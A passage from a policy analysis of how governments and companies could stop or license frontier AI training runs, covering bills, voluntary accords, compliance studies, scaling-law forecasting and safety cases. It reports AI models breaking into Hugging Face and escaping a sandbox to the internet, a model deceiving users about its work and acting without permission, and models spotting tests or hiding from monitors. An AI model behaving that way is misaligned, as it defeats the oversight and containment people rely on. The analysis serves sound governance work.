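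Crowell & Moring's survey describes two narrower proposals. Senator Mark Warner's SAFE AI Act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, lead a process for testing and verifying models, and would ban software meant to bypass safety controls. As the law firm describes it, the bill would improve the evidence for a stop order but would not create the power to issue one.

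Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to maintain the technical ability to shut down their AI systems. The secretary of homeland security could order a shutdown when a system causes certain catastrophic incidents. The other bills mostly leave it to the developer to ensure that a shutdown is technically possible, but an order is useless if nobody can carry it out. However, the secretary could act only after harm had occurred, and no developer can switch off copies of a model whose weights it has published.

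### The proposals of 30 November 2026

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had called in June for compulsory testing and for the government to have the power to block dangerous AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). His essay of 30 November, which also announced a delay to Anthropic's next training run, went further. He proposed five principles for a federal law on the most advanced models, set out in Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese report:

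- Developers would assess risks before they start training a new frontier model, before they use it internally and before they release it. They would also publish serious incidents.
- A government body or an approved outside organisation would test and audit models. Under a clear procedure, the authorities could block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.
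- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with nearly the same access as its employees.
- A model with much greater capabilities would wait about 60 to 90 days before it could help improve the next generation, and an agency could extend the wait.
- The authorities could block a model that lacked the safety and security measures required at its level of capability.

The essay's proposed power to block training goes further than anything in the accounts of Anthropic's own October draft. The draft would also override some state laws, whereas Amodei now wants federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had taken a position between the two, accepting a federal override only if the federal law was at least as strong as the company's proposed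 framework.

| | What the state could stop | Trigger | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Development, internal use or release | Imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary of commerce; a court can review final orders |
| Anthropic's draft | Release or use | Foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | A federal judge, at Commerce's request |
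| Senate draft | Release | An unsafe model | The government; the company can go to court |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A system in operation | Certain catastrophic incidents | Secretary of homeland security |
| Amodei's principles | Training, internal use or release | Unacceptable risk, or protection too weak for the model's capabilities | A government authority, under a clear procedure |

The risk assessment before training is close to a notice rule, but it becomes one only if the law requires the developer to send it to the state. Officials would also need it early enough to act. If the developer filed it on the morning the run began, officials could only interrupt the run after it had started.

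Unlike a waiting period before a run, the 60- to 90-day wait begins once a model exists and people can test it. Amodei wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor without human involvement. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

A simple model shows why the comparison fits. Suppose each generation of models takes d days to build, and must wait w days before it can help build the next. A company can then complete at most 365 / (d + w) generations a year:

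| Days to build a generation | No wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 3.0 a year | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 30 | 12.2 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 36.5 | 5.2 | 3.7 |

A 90-day wait for each new model generation cuts a slow company's output by a third or somewhat more, and a highly automated company's by about nine-tenths. It allows only about four generations a year, however fast a company builds them. These figures assume that development stops during the wait, but a developer could keep using its previous model to improve the next one. It could also release many small updates and claim that none of them increased capabilities enough to trigger the wait. A law would need a test for when a model counts as new, and a rule for unfinished copies that are already useful for research.

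The wait would also reduce the lead over foreign developers. Amodei writes that US companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If a 90-day wait delayed the next generation by the full 90 days, and Chinese companies did not wait, it would reduce that lead by a quarter to a half, and later waits could reduce it further.

A few hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a less specific statement for the company. They proposed shared safety standards and limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. The limits would change over time, and UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) describes them as flexible. Such a limit would need an agreed measure of intelligence and someone with authority to enforce it. As reported, the statement specifies neither, so it is closer to a goal for legislation than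 to a power to stop a run.

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, attacked Amodei's plan for trusting the regulator. According to Freedom Bunker, he complained that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI but not about controlling the officials who could shut it down. He also expects the established companies to write the rules and keep others out. The first criticism is fair, because the essay asks for a clear procedure without laying one out. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses it with written reasons, expiry dates and reports to Congress. But the Act would still let a secretary suspend a model for up to 45 days before a judge could ordinarily review the decision.

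## The case for voluntary commitments, and how they have held

Until Congress passes one of these bills, developers' own promises are almost the only restraint on training runs in the United States. Some people think promises are the right tool for now. Companies can make them within weeks, revise them as the technology changes, and try out practices that legislators might later make compulsory.

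### Rules that companies can try out first

Companies can agree on voluntary commitments faster than legislators can pass laws. Amodei (2026) called for slower development of AI capabilities in *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026, and six companies signed an accord at the White House 17 days later. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, was still a bill in December. Amodei argues that companies should set standards together while legislators work, because laws take time and AI is advancing quickly (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*).

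Karnofsky (2024) makes the fullest argument for revisable promises in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, written for the Carnegie Endowment shortly before he joined Anthropic. He writes that research on AI risks could take decades to mature, and that rules that arrive too early may be badly designed. He would have companies adopt rough safety rules now and improve them through use, as they do with early versions of their products. His main example is the if-then commitment, in which a company might promise that if a model can help an amateur make a biological weapon, the company will protect the weights against criminal gangs before it trains anything more capable. Karnofsky asks critics to worry less about how rigorous such rules are, and more about how often companies revise them and whether companies settle the questions the rules left open.

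Voluntary commitments have sometimes served as a trial for law. When seven companies promised the White House in July 2023 to test their models before release, the administration said it was already preparing an executive order, according to ETO AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. Three months later, Executive Order 14110 required developers to share their test results. Laws can also shape voluntary commitments. Mondaq reports that OpenAI published a voluntary Frontier Governance Framework on the day the Illinois House passed SB 315, and designed it to match the requirements of California, New York and Illinois, which makes it mostly preparation for complying with the law.

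### The White House accord of September 2026

The accord of 29 September 2026 is called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". President Trump signed it with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. As quoted in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, each company promises to:

- run internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, and that keep them from hacking into systems;
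- empower an internal team to check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems;
- have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess the controls;
- designate an independent committee of its board to oversee this work and receive the reports.

None of the four commitments requires a company to tell the government about a training run, however large. The first comes closest because it covers training, but the company does the monitoring and reports to its own board.

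The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, defended the accord in October. It likes that companies choose their own auditors and that the auditors need no government licence, which avoids the usual licensing delays. Audits can find a flaw in a company's procedures before it causes harm. If an accident happens anyway, the audit record would help a court decide whether the company was reckless or followed the best practice of the time.

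Cato also thinks the promises could have legal force, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that break public commitments. For example, a 2012 order settled the FTC's charges that Facebook had broken its privacy promises to users, and in 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. But the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception. It must obtain an order and then show that the company broke it. In Facebook's case, the penalty came seven years after the order, much longer than the months a training run takes.

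The FTC would also need a promise specific enough to be shown false. It could easily pursue a company that falsely claimed to have hired an outside auditor, but Cato itself asks who would decide whether internal controls are "robust". The accord names no common auditor and no testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so a company can pick a lenient auditor and an easy test.

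Cato concedes other gaps. A new developer that never signed would not have broken any promise, although courts might eventually treat the accord as the industry standard. Smaller companies had no say in rules that may later apply to them. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, among those who attended but did not sign.

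The accord also places no limits on the government. Companies do not know whether a good audit would protect them from prosecution, or whether a bad one might lead officials to impose export controls, as they did on Anthropic in June. Cato considers this latitude open to abuse. The accord was meant to spare companies from heavy-handed regulation, but a statute with defined powers would treat them more predictably. The signed text leaves room for one in time: "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

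### Voluntary notice of a training run

A voluntary scheme can include advance notice. *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, by Mulani and Whittlestone (GovAI, 2023), suggested a pilot in which leading developers would send reports on their largest training runs to the UK's Office for Artificial Intelligence. Three companies had just promised the British government early access to their models, but Mulani and Whittlestone thought access to finished models would not give officials enough foresight.

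Each report would state the amount of computation, the training time, the number and type of chips, how the chips are connected, where they are, and who owns them. It would also describe the model's intended uses and give the results of any tests for dangerous capabilities. The company would file a first version before training, ideally at least a month ahead, and fuller versions during training and around release. A policy manager and two technical experts could run the pilot.

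This is close to a plain notice rule without the legal duty. A developer with nothing to hide has little reason to refuse, but without that duty, a developer planning something alarming can stay out, and its run is the one officials most need to hear about. Mulani and Whittlestone also worried that a company might stop running a test if reporting a bad result could lead to trouble. They suggested assurances about how officials would use the information, and possibly some protection from liability.

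The largest voluntary schemes since then, the White House commitments of July 2023 and the accord of 2026, did not include a month's notice of training.

### How companies kept the promises of 2023

The July 2023 commitments applied to models more powerful than any then on the market and were to last until regulation covered the same issues, according to Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies*. The eight commitments included testing models, sharing information about dangers with governments and other companies, and protecting unreleased weights. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024.

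In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked whether all 16 companies had kept their commitments. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company runs a programme to detect insider threats. A company earned a point only if its own documents, published by the end of 2024, showed that it had done what it promised. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed on 76 percent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

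| What Wang and colleagues scored | Average |
|---|---|
| All 30 questions, all 16 companies | 53% |
| The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association | 74% |
| The ten other companies | 41% |
| Marking AI-made images and sound | 92% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 17% |
| Sharing non-public information with government | 12.5% |

OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored 13. The 92 percent score for marking images and sound is inflated because companies that make no such models received the points automatically. For weight security, the paper gives both 17 and 22.9 percent, but only the lower figure fits its other results. Eleven companies met none of the three requirements, three met two each, and the remaining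 two must have met one each. The total is therefore 8 points out of a possible 48, or 17 percent.

The two weakest results in the table matter most for training runs, because both concern what happens before release. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing with government, through agreements that let a federal institute test their models.

A company with a low score may still have kept its word, because most of the commitments did not require companies to publish what they had done, and companies have good reason to keep some security measures secret. The scoring was also generous in places. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms hides some abuse. It is also unclear from the study whether the promises changed companies' behaviour. The first seven signatories averaged 69 percent and the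 next eight 45 percent, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices already fitted the commitments better.

Their main complaint is that nobody set up a way to check whether companies kept their commitments. They recommend precise promises tailored to each kind of company, and a public report after a set period, such as six months. The accord of 2026 improves on this by adding external auditors, but the published text does not require companies to publish the audits.

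### Promises to stop

Sixteen companies went further at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They promised to publish frameworks describing the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Unlike the White House promises, this one could stop a training run. But each company sets its own level and judges whether its models have reached it.

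Twelve companies had published safety frameworks by late 2025, when the non-profit SaferAI scored them in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. SaferAI used 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where accidents can kill people, and the scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. They measure the quality of the written plans, not how carefully the companies behave.

Anthropic made a similar promise on its own in 2023. Its Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. The company removed that pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new version relies more on published plans and risk reports.

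Karnofsky counts the ability to revise a policy as a strength, and the company is more candid in the new policy about what it would do under pressure. But a pause matters most when rivals are close behind, and the revised policy drops the pledge to pause in that situation. Because the policy was only a promise, its form did not prevent the company from withdrawing the pledge just before it became hard to keep.

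California's SB 53 penalises a large developer that breaks its published safety framework, but it offers only partial protection. Zvi points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for that law separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Breaking the voluntary policy would therefore probably not violate the Act by itself.

### A federal scheme that companies may refuse

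The federal government's scheme is also voluntary. Executive Order 14409 invites developers to share frontier models with officials shortly before release, and it sets no compute threshold. According to Mondaq, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, and the agency is also responsible for developing classified tests of the models' hacking abilities.

Officials can adjust a secret standard quickly, and publishing it might help attackers. But while the standard is secret, outsiders cannot tell which models the scheme covers, so they may not notice when a developer declines to take part. The scheme also starts too late to affect a training run.

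A developer that refuses a voluntary arrangement breaks no law, but after the export controls on Anthropic in June, it may not feel free to refuse. Some of the apparent success of these arrangements in 2026 may therefore be due to the government's other powers.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI interrupted training twice in 2026 without any legal order, both times after a failure. After its models broke into Hugging Face, it paused the reward-based training that prepares its latest models for release. The pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*. Lotz reports that in September the company delayed training of its most powerful models after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet.

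Anthropic's delay was different because no accident prompted it. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He said the company would use the time to improve security and alignment, and would wait longer if progress was too slow, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). He called six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and planned to move or hire more than 100 others.

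Amodei also announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. It may still use the model for safety work during that time. If each generation takes 120 days to build, the wait reduces the maximum from 3.0 generations a year to 2.7. If each takes 10 days, the maximum falls from 36.5 to 15.2. The rule would therefore have a small effect now, and a large one only if development became as fast as Amodei fears.

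In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) considers a 14-day wait per generation hopelessly inadequate. In his optimistic case, six more generations would separate the start of full self-improvement from a critical level of capability, so the waits would total 84 days. That is little time to solve the problems Amodei describes, though Amodei himself calls the rule a small first step and wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

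Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, makes a sharper criticism, questioning whether anyone outside Anthropic could verify that the delay happened. Outsiders never saw the original start date, and the company decides when its security is good enough to begin. It also decides which research counts as safety work under the 14-day rule.

There is some outside evidence for the delay. Anthropic had told prospective investors on 26 October, in the registration document for its stock-market listing, that it had postponed pre-training by more than a month. Because a false statement there could bring lawsuits, the blog's author accepts that the company postponed something. Shareholders can sue a listed company over statements that materially mislead them, so lawsuits are now a way to enforce Anthropic's promises generally.

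Independent evaluators inside the company could check more, including whether staff were using a new model for forbidden research. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised such evaluators access similar to an employee's. Zvi reports that the companies have let evaluators in but have not given them the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

These pauses show that developers will sometimes accept delay, and that leaders who take the risks seriously can act faster than a regulator. They are weaker evidence that promises bind developers. OpenAI decided to pause after things went wrong, and Anthropic delayed a run nine months after dropping its pledge to do so whenever safety lagged. Diario TI notes that Amodei presents the new measures as experiments, which leaves the company free to end them.

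### When a promise to wait holds

A small example helps to explain this record. Two companies, A and B, each decide whether to wait for better safeguards before a training run. The payoffs are invented:

| | B waits | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 3 each | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | 2 each |

The companies face the same dilemma as the two developers in the case for licensing. Each gets 1 more by racing than by waiting, whatever the other does, so both race and each gets 2.

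Now suppose both promise to wait. The promise changes nothing unless breaking it costs something. Let q be the chance that someone detects a breach, and S the sanction that follows. Breaking the promise gains 1 and costs q × S on average, so a company that cares only about its payoff keeps its word when:

q × S > 1

If outsiders would detect one breach in four, the sanction must exceed 4 to deter a breach, and 4 is everything the company earns by racing alone. If they would detect one in ten, it must exceed 10. The 2026 accord sets no sanction, and outsiders can hardly observe a training schedule. On these numbers, the accord is unlikely to hold back a company that wants to race.

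Repeated dealings can provide the missing sanction. Suppose the companies face the same choice repeatedly, with an 80 percent chance each time of another round, so that four more rounds follow on average. If a detected breach ends cooperation for good, both companies' profits fall from 3 to 2 in every later round, and the cheater loses an average of 4 in future profit. S is then 4, and the promise holds if the chance of detection exceeds 25 percent. If the chance of another round is only 50 percent, S falls to 1, and even certain detection leaves the cheater no worse off.

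An AI company that thinks the next model or two will decide the race has little future cooperation to lose by breaking a promise. Promises would therefore weaken as full self-improvement approached, when they were most needed. More competitors also make cooperation harder to sustain, because one company that breaks its commitments can endanger everyone. Amodei gives a similar reason for thinking that self-regulation is not enough.

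**Reputation** works through employees, customers and investors as well as rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which responsible companies attract better staff and others copy them to compete. He asks Anthropic's recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in those practices. In the example, if waiting attracted staff and customers worth 1.5, a company would get 4.5 by waiting alongside its rival, more than the 4 it would get by racing, so no sanction would be needed to make it wait.

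The evidence for this effect is mainly Amodei's own account, and he has an interest in believing it. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day he announced the delay. The rise may not have been a reward for caution, because an index provider was adding the company to its indexes at the close of trading, which forced some funds to buy. A company can also improve its reputation by only appearing cautious, so concern for reputation is a poor way to enforce a promise that outsiders cannot check.

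Liability does not require anyone to detect the breach in advance. Suppose racing adds a 2 percent chance of an accident for which the company must pay 25. The company then expects to lose an extra 0.5 by racing, so q × S only has to exceed 0.5. A published promise can help the victims, because a court can compare it with what the company did. But a company cannot pay more than it owns, and an accident may be hard to trace to a decision made before training. In a passage Zvi quotes, Amodei wants existing liability to remain in force alongside new regulation and rejects the view that liability alone would ensure safety.

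Competition law is another obstacle, since rivals that agree to delay their products may be breaking it. Amodei acknowledged in September that some forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" without government support, and NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that he suggested limited exemptions for cooperation on safety. Without an exemption, each company may have to decide alone whether to wait, and a company that waits alone gets a payoff of 1.

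## Whether a run can be judged before it begins

Requiring a licence to train is worth the extra burden only if officials can learn something useful from a developer's plan before the run starts. They could try to forecast how dangerous the model will be, or check whether the developer is ready to handle a dangerous one. Forecasts of particular abilities have a poor record, but officials can examine most of a developer's preparations in advance.

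### What scaling laws predict

Developers can predict a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. At each point in a test document, the model assigns a probability p to the token that comes next, and the loss is the average of −ln p. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of 0. Some researchers call the loss log-perplexity, because perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss.

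Loss falls smoothly as developers add parameters and data. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at DeepMind and fitted a formula to the results, known as a scaling law:

L ≈ 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

Here L is the loss, and N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens. The 1.69 is the loss that would remain however large the model and its data became. For a run with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

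L ≈ 1.69 + 0.046 + 0.084 = 1.82

With ten times the compute, and N and D each about 3.2 times larger, the loss would fall to 1.78. The constants depend on the data and the architecture, so each developer fits its own from small runs. OpenAI did this for GPT-4, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) states that the predicted final loss was accurate.

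Someone must also forecast particular abilities, because a drop in loss from 1.82 to 1.78 does not show whether the model could hack into a bank. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's success on a set of programming problems quite well from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. But on Hindsight Neglect, which tests whether a model can judge decisions without being swayed by how they turned out, larger models had been doing worse until GPT-4 unexpectedly reversed the trend.

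Owen (2024) measured the errors more systematically in *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* He fitted curves to the results of eleven model architectures and used them to predict the scores of models with ten times more compute. The predictions were off by an average of 6 percentage points for the mean score on a large collection of difficult tasks, and by 18 points for single tasks. If a developer forecast that its model would solve 50 percent of a set of hacking problems, an 18-point error would mean a true result of 32 or 68 percent, and some errors would be larger.

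Lourie, Hu and Cho reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025). They re-examined published data and found that performance improved predictably in only 39 percent of cases, and that small changes to an experiment could change the trend completely. Both studies used models much smaller than today's largest, and neither tested forecasts of the most dangerous abilities.

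### Why abilities can appear suddenly

A steady improvement in single steps can produce a sudden improvement in tasks that need many steps. Suppose a task needs 20 correct steps in a row. A model that gets each step right 80 percent of the time completes the task about 1 percent of the time. At 90 percent per step it succeeds 12 percent of the time, and at 99 percent it succeeds 82 percent. A tester who measured single steps would see the improvement coming, but would first have to guess which task to break into steps. A commenter on the forum LessWrong suggests, under *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage*, that the loss curve looks smooth because it averages hundreds or thousands of abrupt improvements.

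OpenAI's record illustrates the difficulty. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reported the loss of the company's models on its internal code. The middle column below converts each loss into the typical probability the model gave the right token, assuming natural logarithms.

| Loss | Typical probability of the right token | What Pachocki associates with it |
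|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Over 45% | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking mathematical results |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (expected next) | 50% to 51% | Further transformative abilities, as yet unknown |

Pachocki writes that it was "not at all clear a priori" that these abilities would appear at these levels. He adds that he does not know what the next ones will be, and that OpenAI may not be testing for them. An official reviewing an application will rarely know more about the planned model than the developer's chief scientist.

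Loss also doesn't measure improvements made after pre-training. Zvi observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although post-training and step-by-step reasoning greatly improved the models. A forecast of loss would have missed nearly all of that progress.

A lower loss also doesn't always mean a more accurate model, as *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically. On ten yes-or-no questions, a model that gets eight right and is always 80 percent confident has a loss of 0.50. A model that gets nine right but is always 99.9 percent confident has a loss of 0.69, because its single mistake adds so much to the loss.

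Developers can instead prepare for the worst case. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported that the company was planning as though each new model might pose a "high" risk. This approach is useful for a regulator because it replaces an unanswerable question about the future model with one about the developer's present safeguards.

### What officials can inspect in advance

Most of these safeguards must exist before the run starts, so officials can look at them directly.

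| What the developer submits | How officials could check it | What they still would not know |
|---|---|---|
| Planned compute and data | Recalculate the compute and compare it with the chips reserved | Whether the plan will change |
| Tests of the previous model | Repeat some of them | Whether the new model will behave the same way |
| Security of the weights | Inspect the data centre and try to break in | Which flaws the inspectors missed |
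| Isolation of the training environment | Have existing models try to escape | Whether a stronger model could escape |
| Criteria for stopping | Hold a drill | Whether managers will follow them under pressure |

Tests of the previous model are the least reliable evidence available before a run. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September because it did worse on alignment tests than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the company's head of safety systems, who told *The Wall Street Journal* that the new model deceived users more about what it had done. It also continued with tasks without asking permission. Good results for GPT-6 Astra would have given officials false confidence in its successor.

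Isolation is easier to test. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now trains its frontier models in sandboxes, which are restricted environments without live internet access, and has teams of its strongest models try to escape. Officials could require the same exercise and watch it.

Regulators should not expect an inspection before a run to find every flaw. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes how OpenAI used a two-week pause in August to strengthen its research environments and attack them in tests. On 20 September a model in training nevertheless reached the internet through a misconfigured DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report.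 OpenAI's engineers had full access and either missed the flaw in August or introduced it afterwards, so visiting inspectors would probably do no better.

A drill can show whether the developer can stop a run. OpenAI has built a control that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but someone must first decide to give the order. Under the rules OpenAI described in August, it aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern, and staff then had 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm. A model could therefore have kept acting for an hour before anyone had to use the control.

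### Safety cases for training

A safety case combines such evidence into one argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes it as an argument for deploying a system in a given context. Before training there is no finished system to assess, so the developer must instead show that the training run is unlikely to cause serious harm, even if the model turns out to be more capable or less obedient than expected.

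OpenAI published guidelines for such arguments on 28 September 2026, eight days after the DNS incident. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for "structured safety documentation" before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the reward-based part of post-training. The documentation covers three safeguards, which The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes in detail:

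- **Alignment training.** Staff and AI agents check the training tasks for flaws that would let a model earn rewards by cheating. The developer also tracks whether the model recognises that it is being tested, and sets levels at which this would block the run.
- **Containment.** Testers use saved copies of the model in training to look for ways out of the sandbox. The developer keeps records of what the model did in a form that nobody can alter.
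- **Monitoring.** A live system looks for misbehaviour, alerts a person on duty and can pause the run automatically.

An invented example shows how the three combine. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the model tries to attack an outside computer, a 5 percent chance that containment fails if it tries, and a 10 percent chance that monitoring then fails too. The chance of a successful attack is 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000. But a model that can defeat containment may also be good at hiding from the monitors. If monitoring fails half the time in those cases, the chance rises to 1 in 400. A reviewer must therefore ask whether one failure makes the next more likely, and nobody has measured this well for a model more capable than any before it.

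According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, OpenAI also wants a staff member outside the training team to write a report disputing the argument, and the training team must reply. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, each of whom can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the evidence. The company has to be ready to pause every affected run if a new problem, such as a newly discovered security flaw, undermines the case.

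This is already an approval procedure, except that the company approves its own runs. A licensing agency could replace the senior leaders or add its own veto to theirs. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, since each new level of capability brings behaviour nobody has seen before. OpenAI was using safety cases by November.

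The guidelines leave out pre-training, although Pachocki thinks surprising abilities arise mainly there. The omission has some logic, because a model in pre-training only predicts text, whereas in reinforcement learning it often uses tools and can do damage. But thieves can steal the weights at either stage, so a legal requirement would also have to cover security during pre-training. The guidelines also have no clear legal force. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its compliance document for California and EU law, covers models the company has deployed externally and, in some cases, internally.

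### Approval at checkpoints

Officials who cannot forecast the final model can still approve the run in stages by testing checkpoints, the copies of the model that developers save during training. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that companies' safety policies typically call for tests during training as well as before and after deployment.

*Certified Safe* shows how a regulator could use these tests. In its application, the developer predicts the model's scores at each checkpoint, with a range for each. Suppose it predicts that the model will solve 20 to 30 percent of a set of hacking problems a quarter of the way through the run, but the model solves 45 percent. The developer must then revise its later predictions. If the revised predictions go well beyond what its security was meant to handle, it must improve the security, and the regulator may pause the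 run. Developers have a reason to predict accurately, because predicting too low risks a pause and predicting too high means paying for safeguards they don't need.

Checkpoints also reduce how far a forecast must extrapolate. A developer whose largest model used 10^25 FLOP must extrapolate over a tenfold increase in compute to predict a 10^26 FLOP run. Halfway through the run, only a doubling remains, so the forecast should be more accurate. Because a sudden jump in capabilities can still occur between two checkpoints, the report recommends running tests that need few resources very often and the full set less often.

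An unfinished model may do badly on a checkpoint test only because nobody has yet trained it to follow instructions or use tools, so testers need to give each checkpoint some of that training first. The model may also behave well because it recognises the test. Pachocki expects this problem to grow and the main methods of checking alignment to become less reliable as loss falls. Checkpoint tests may therefore be least reliable for the most capable models.

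OpenAI has proposed a version of staged approval for the whole industry. *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and Brockman published on 30 November, would require developers to show sufficient safeguards before their models pass successive thresholds, set by perplexity combined with other evaluations. Before the first threshold, a developer would mainly have to show that others can still monitor what its models are doing. Since scaling laws predict loss well, a developer could tell before pre-training whether a run was likely to cross a threshold.

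The obstacle is measurement. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that companies use different test data, that Microsoft's AI chief considers their scores not directly comparable, and that Pachocki named no first limit or date. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's figures because they come from its private code. A regulator would need its own test data, kept secret so that developers could not train on it.

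### What a licence could depend on

The evidence supports a licence that depends on the developer's preparations (secure weights, an isolated training environment, working monitors and a tested way to stop), with further approvals at checkpoints, but not one that requires officials to find in advance that the finished model will be safe. Officials would have to refuse nearly every frontier run or approve runs on a guess. *Certified Safe* comes close to requiring too much, because its regulator would probably reject an application whose predicted abilities it could not verify, although the paper allows wide prediction ranges for novel models. A regulator could require predictions of loss and of results on known tests, and use them mainly to notice when a run departs from its plan.

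Even this licence would prevent harm only where inspectors find a weakness that the developer would otherwise have left unfixed. That probably happens more often at careless companies than at those that already test their own defences by attacking them. The DNS incident suggests that some weaknesses would survive both kinds of review.

A developer could put all the same material in a notice, but the regimes differ in what happens when officials find a fault. Suppose a developer files its safety case on 1 March, and on 20 March inspectors discover that one employee could copy the weights without anyone noticing. Under a licence, the run has not begun, so there are no weights to steal. Under a plain notice rule, the run may have started on 2 March, in which case the partly trained model has been exposed for 18 days. Under a 30-day waiting period, officials have until 31 March to object.

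A waiting period can therefore protect the public almost as well as this kind of licence, if officials have the power to inspect the site and object to poor preparations, and finish in time. The law would also have to start the 30 days only when the developer's file is complete. Otherwise a developer could submit a safety case with too little detail and wait for the period to end, whereas under a licence this would delay only the developer.

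A plain notice rule would also have to list the tests a notice must include, because a developer that doesn't need approval has little reason to run them.

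## Which training runs a compute threshold catches

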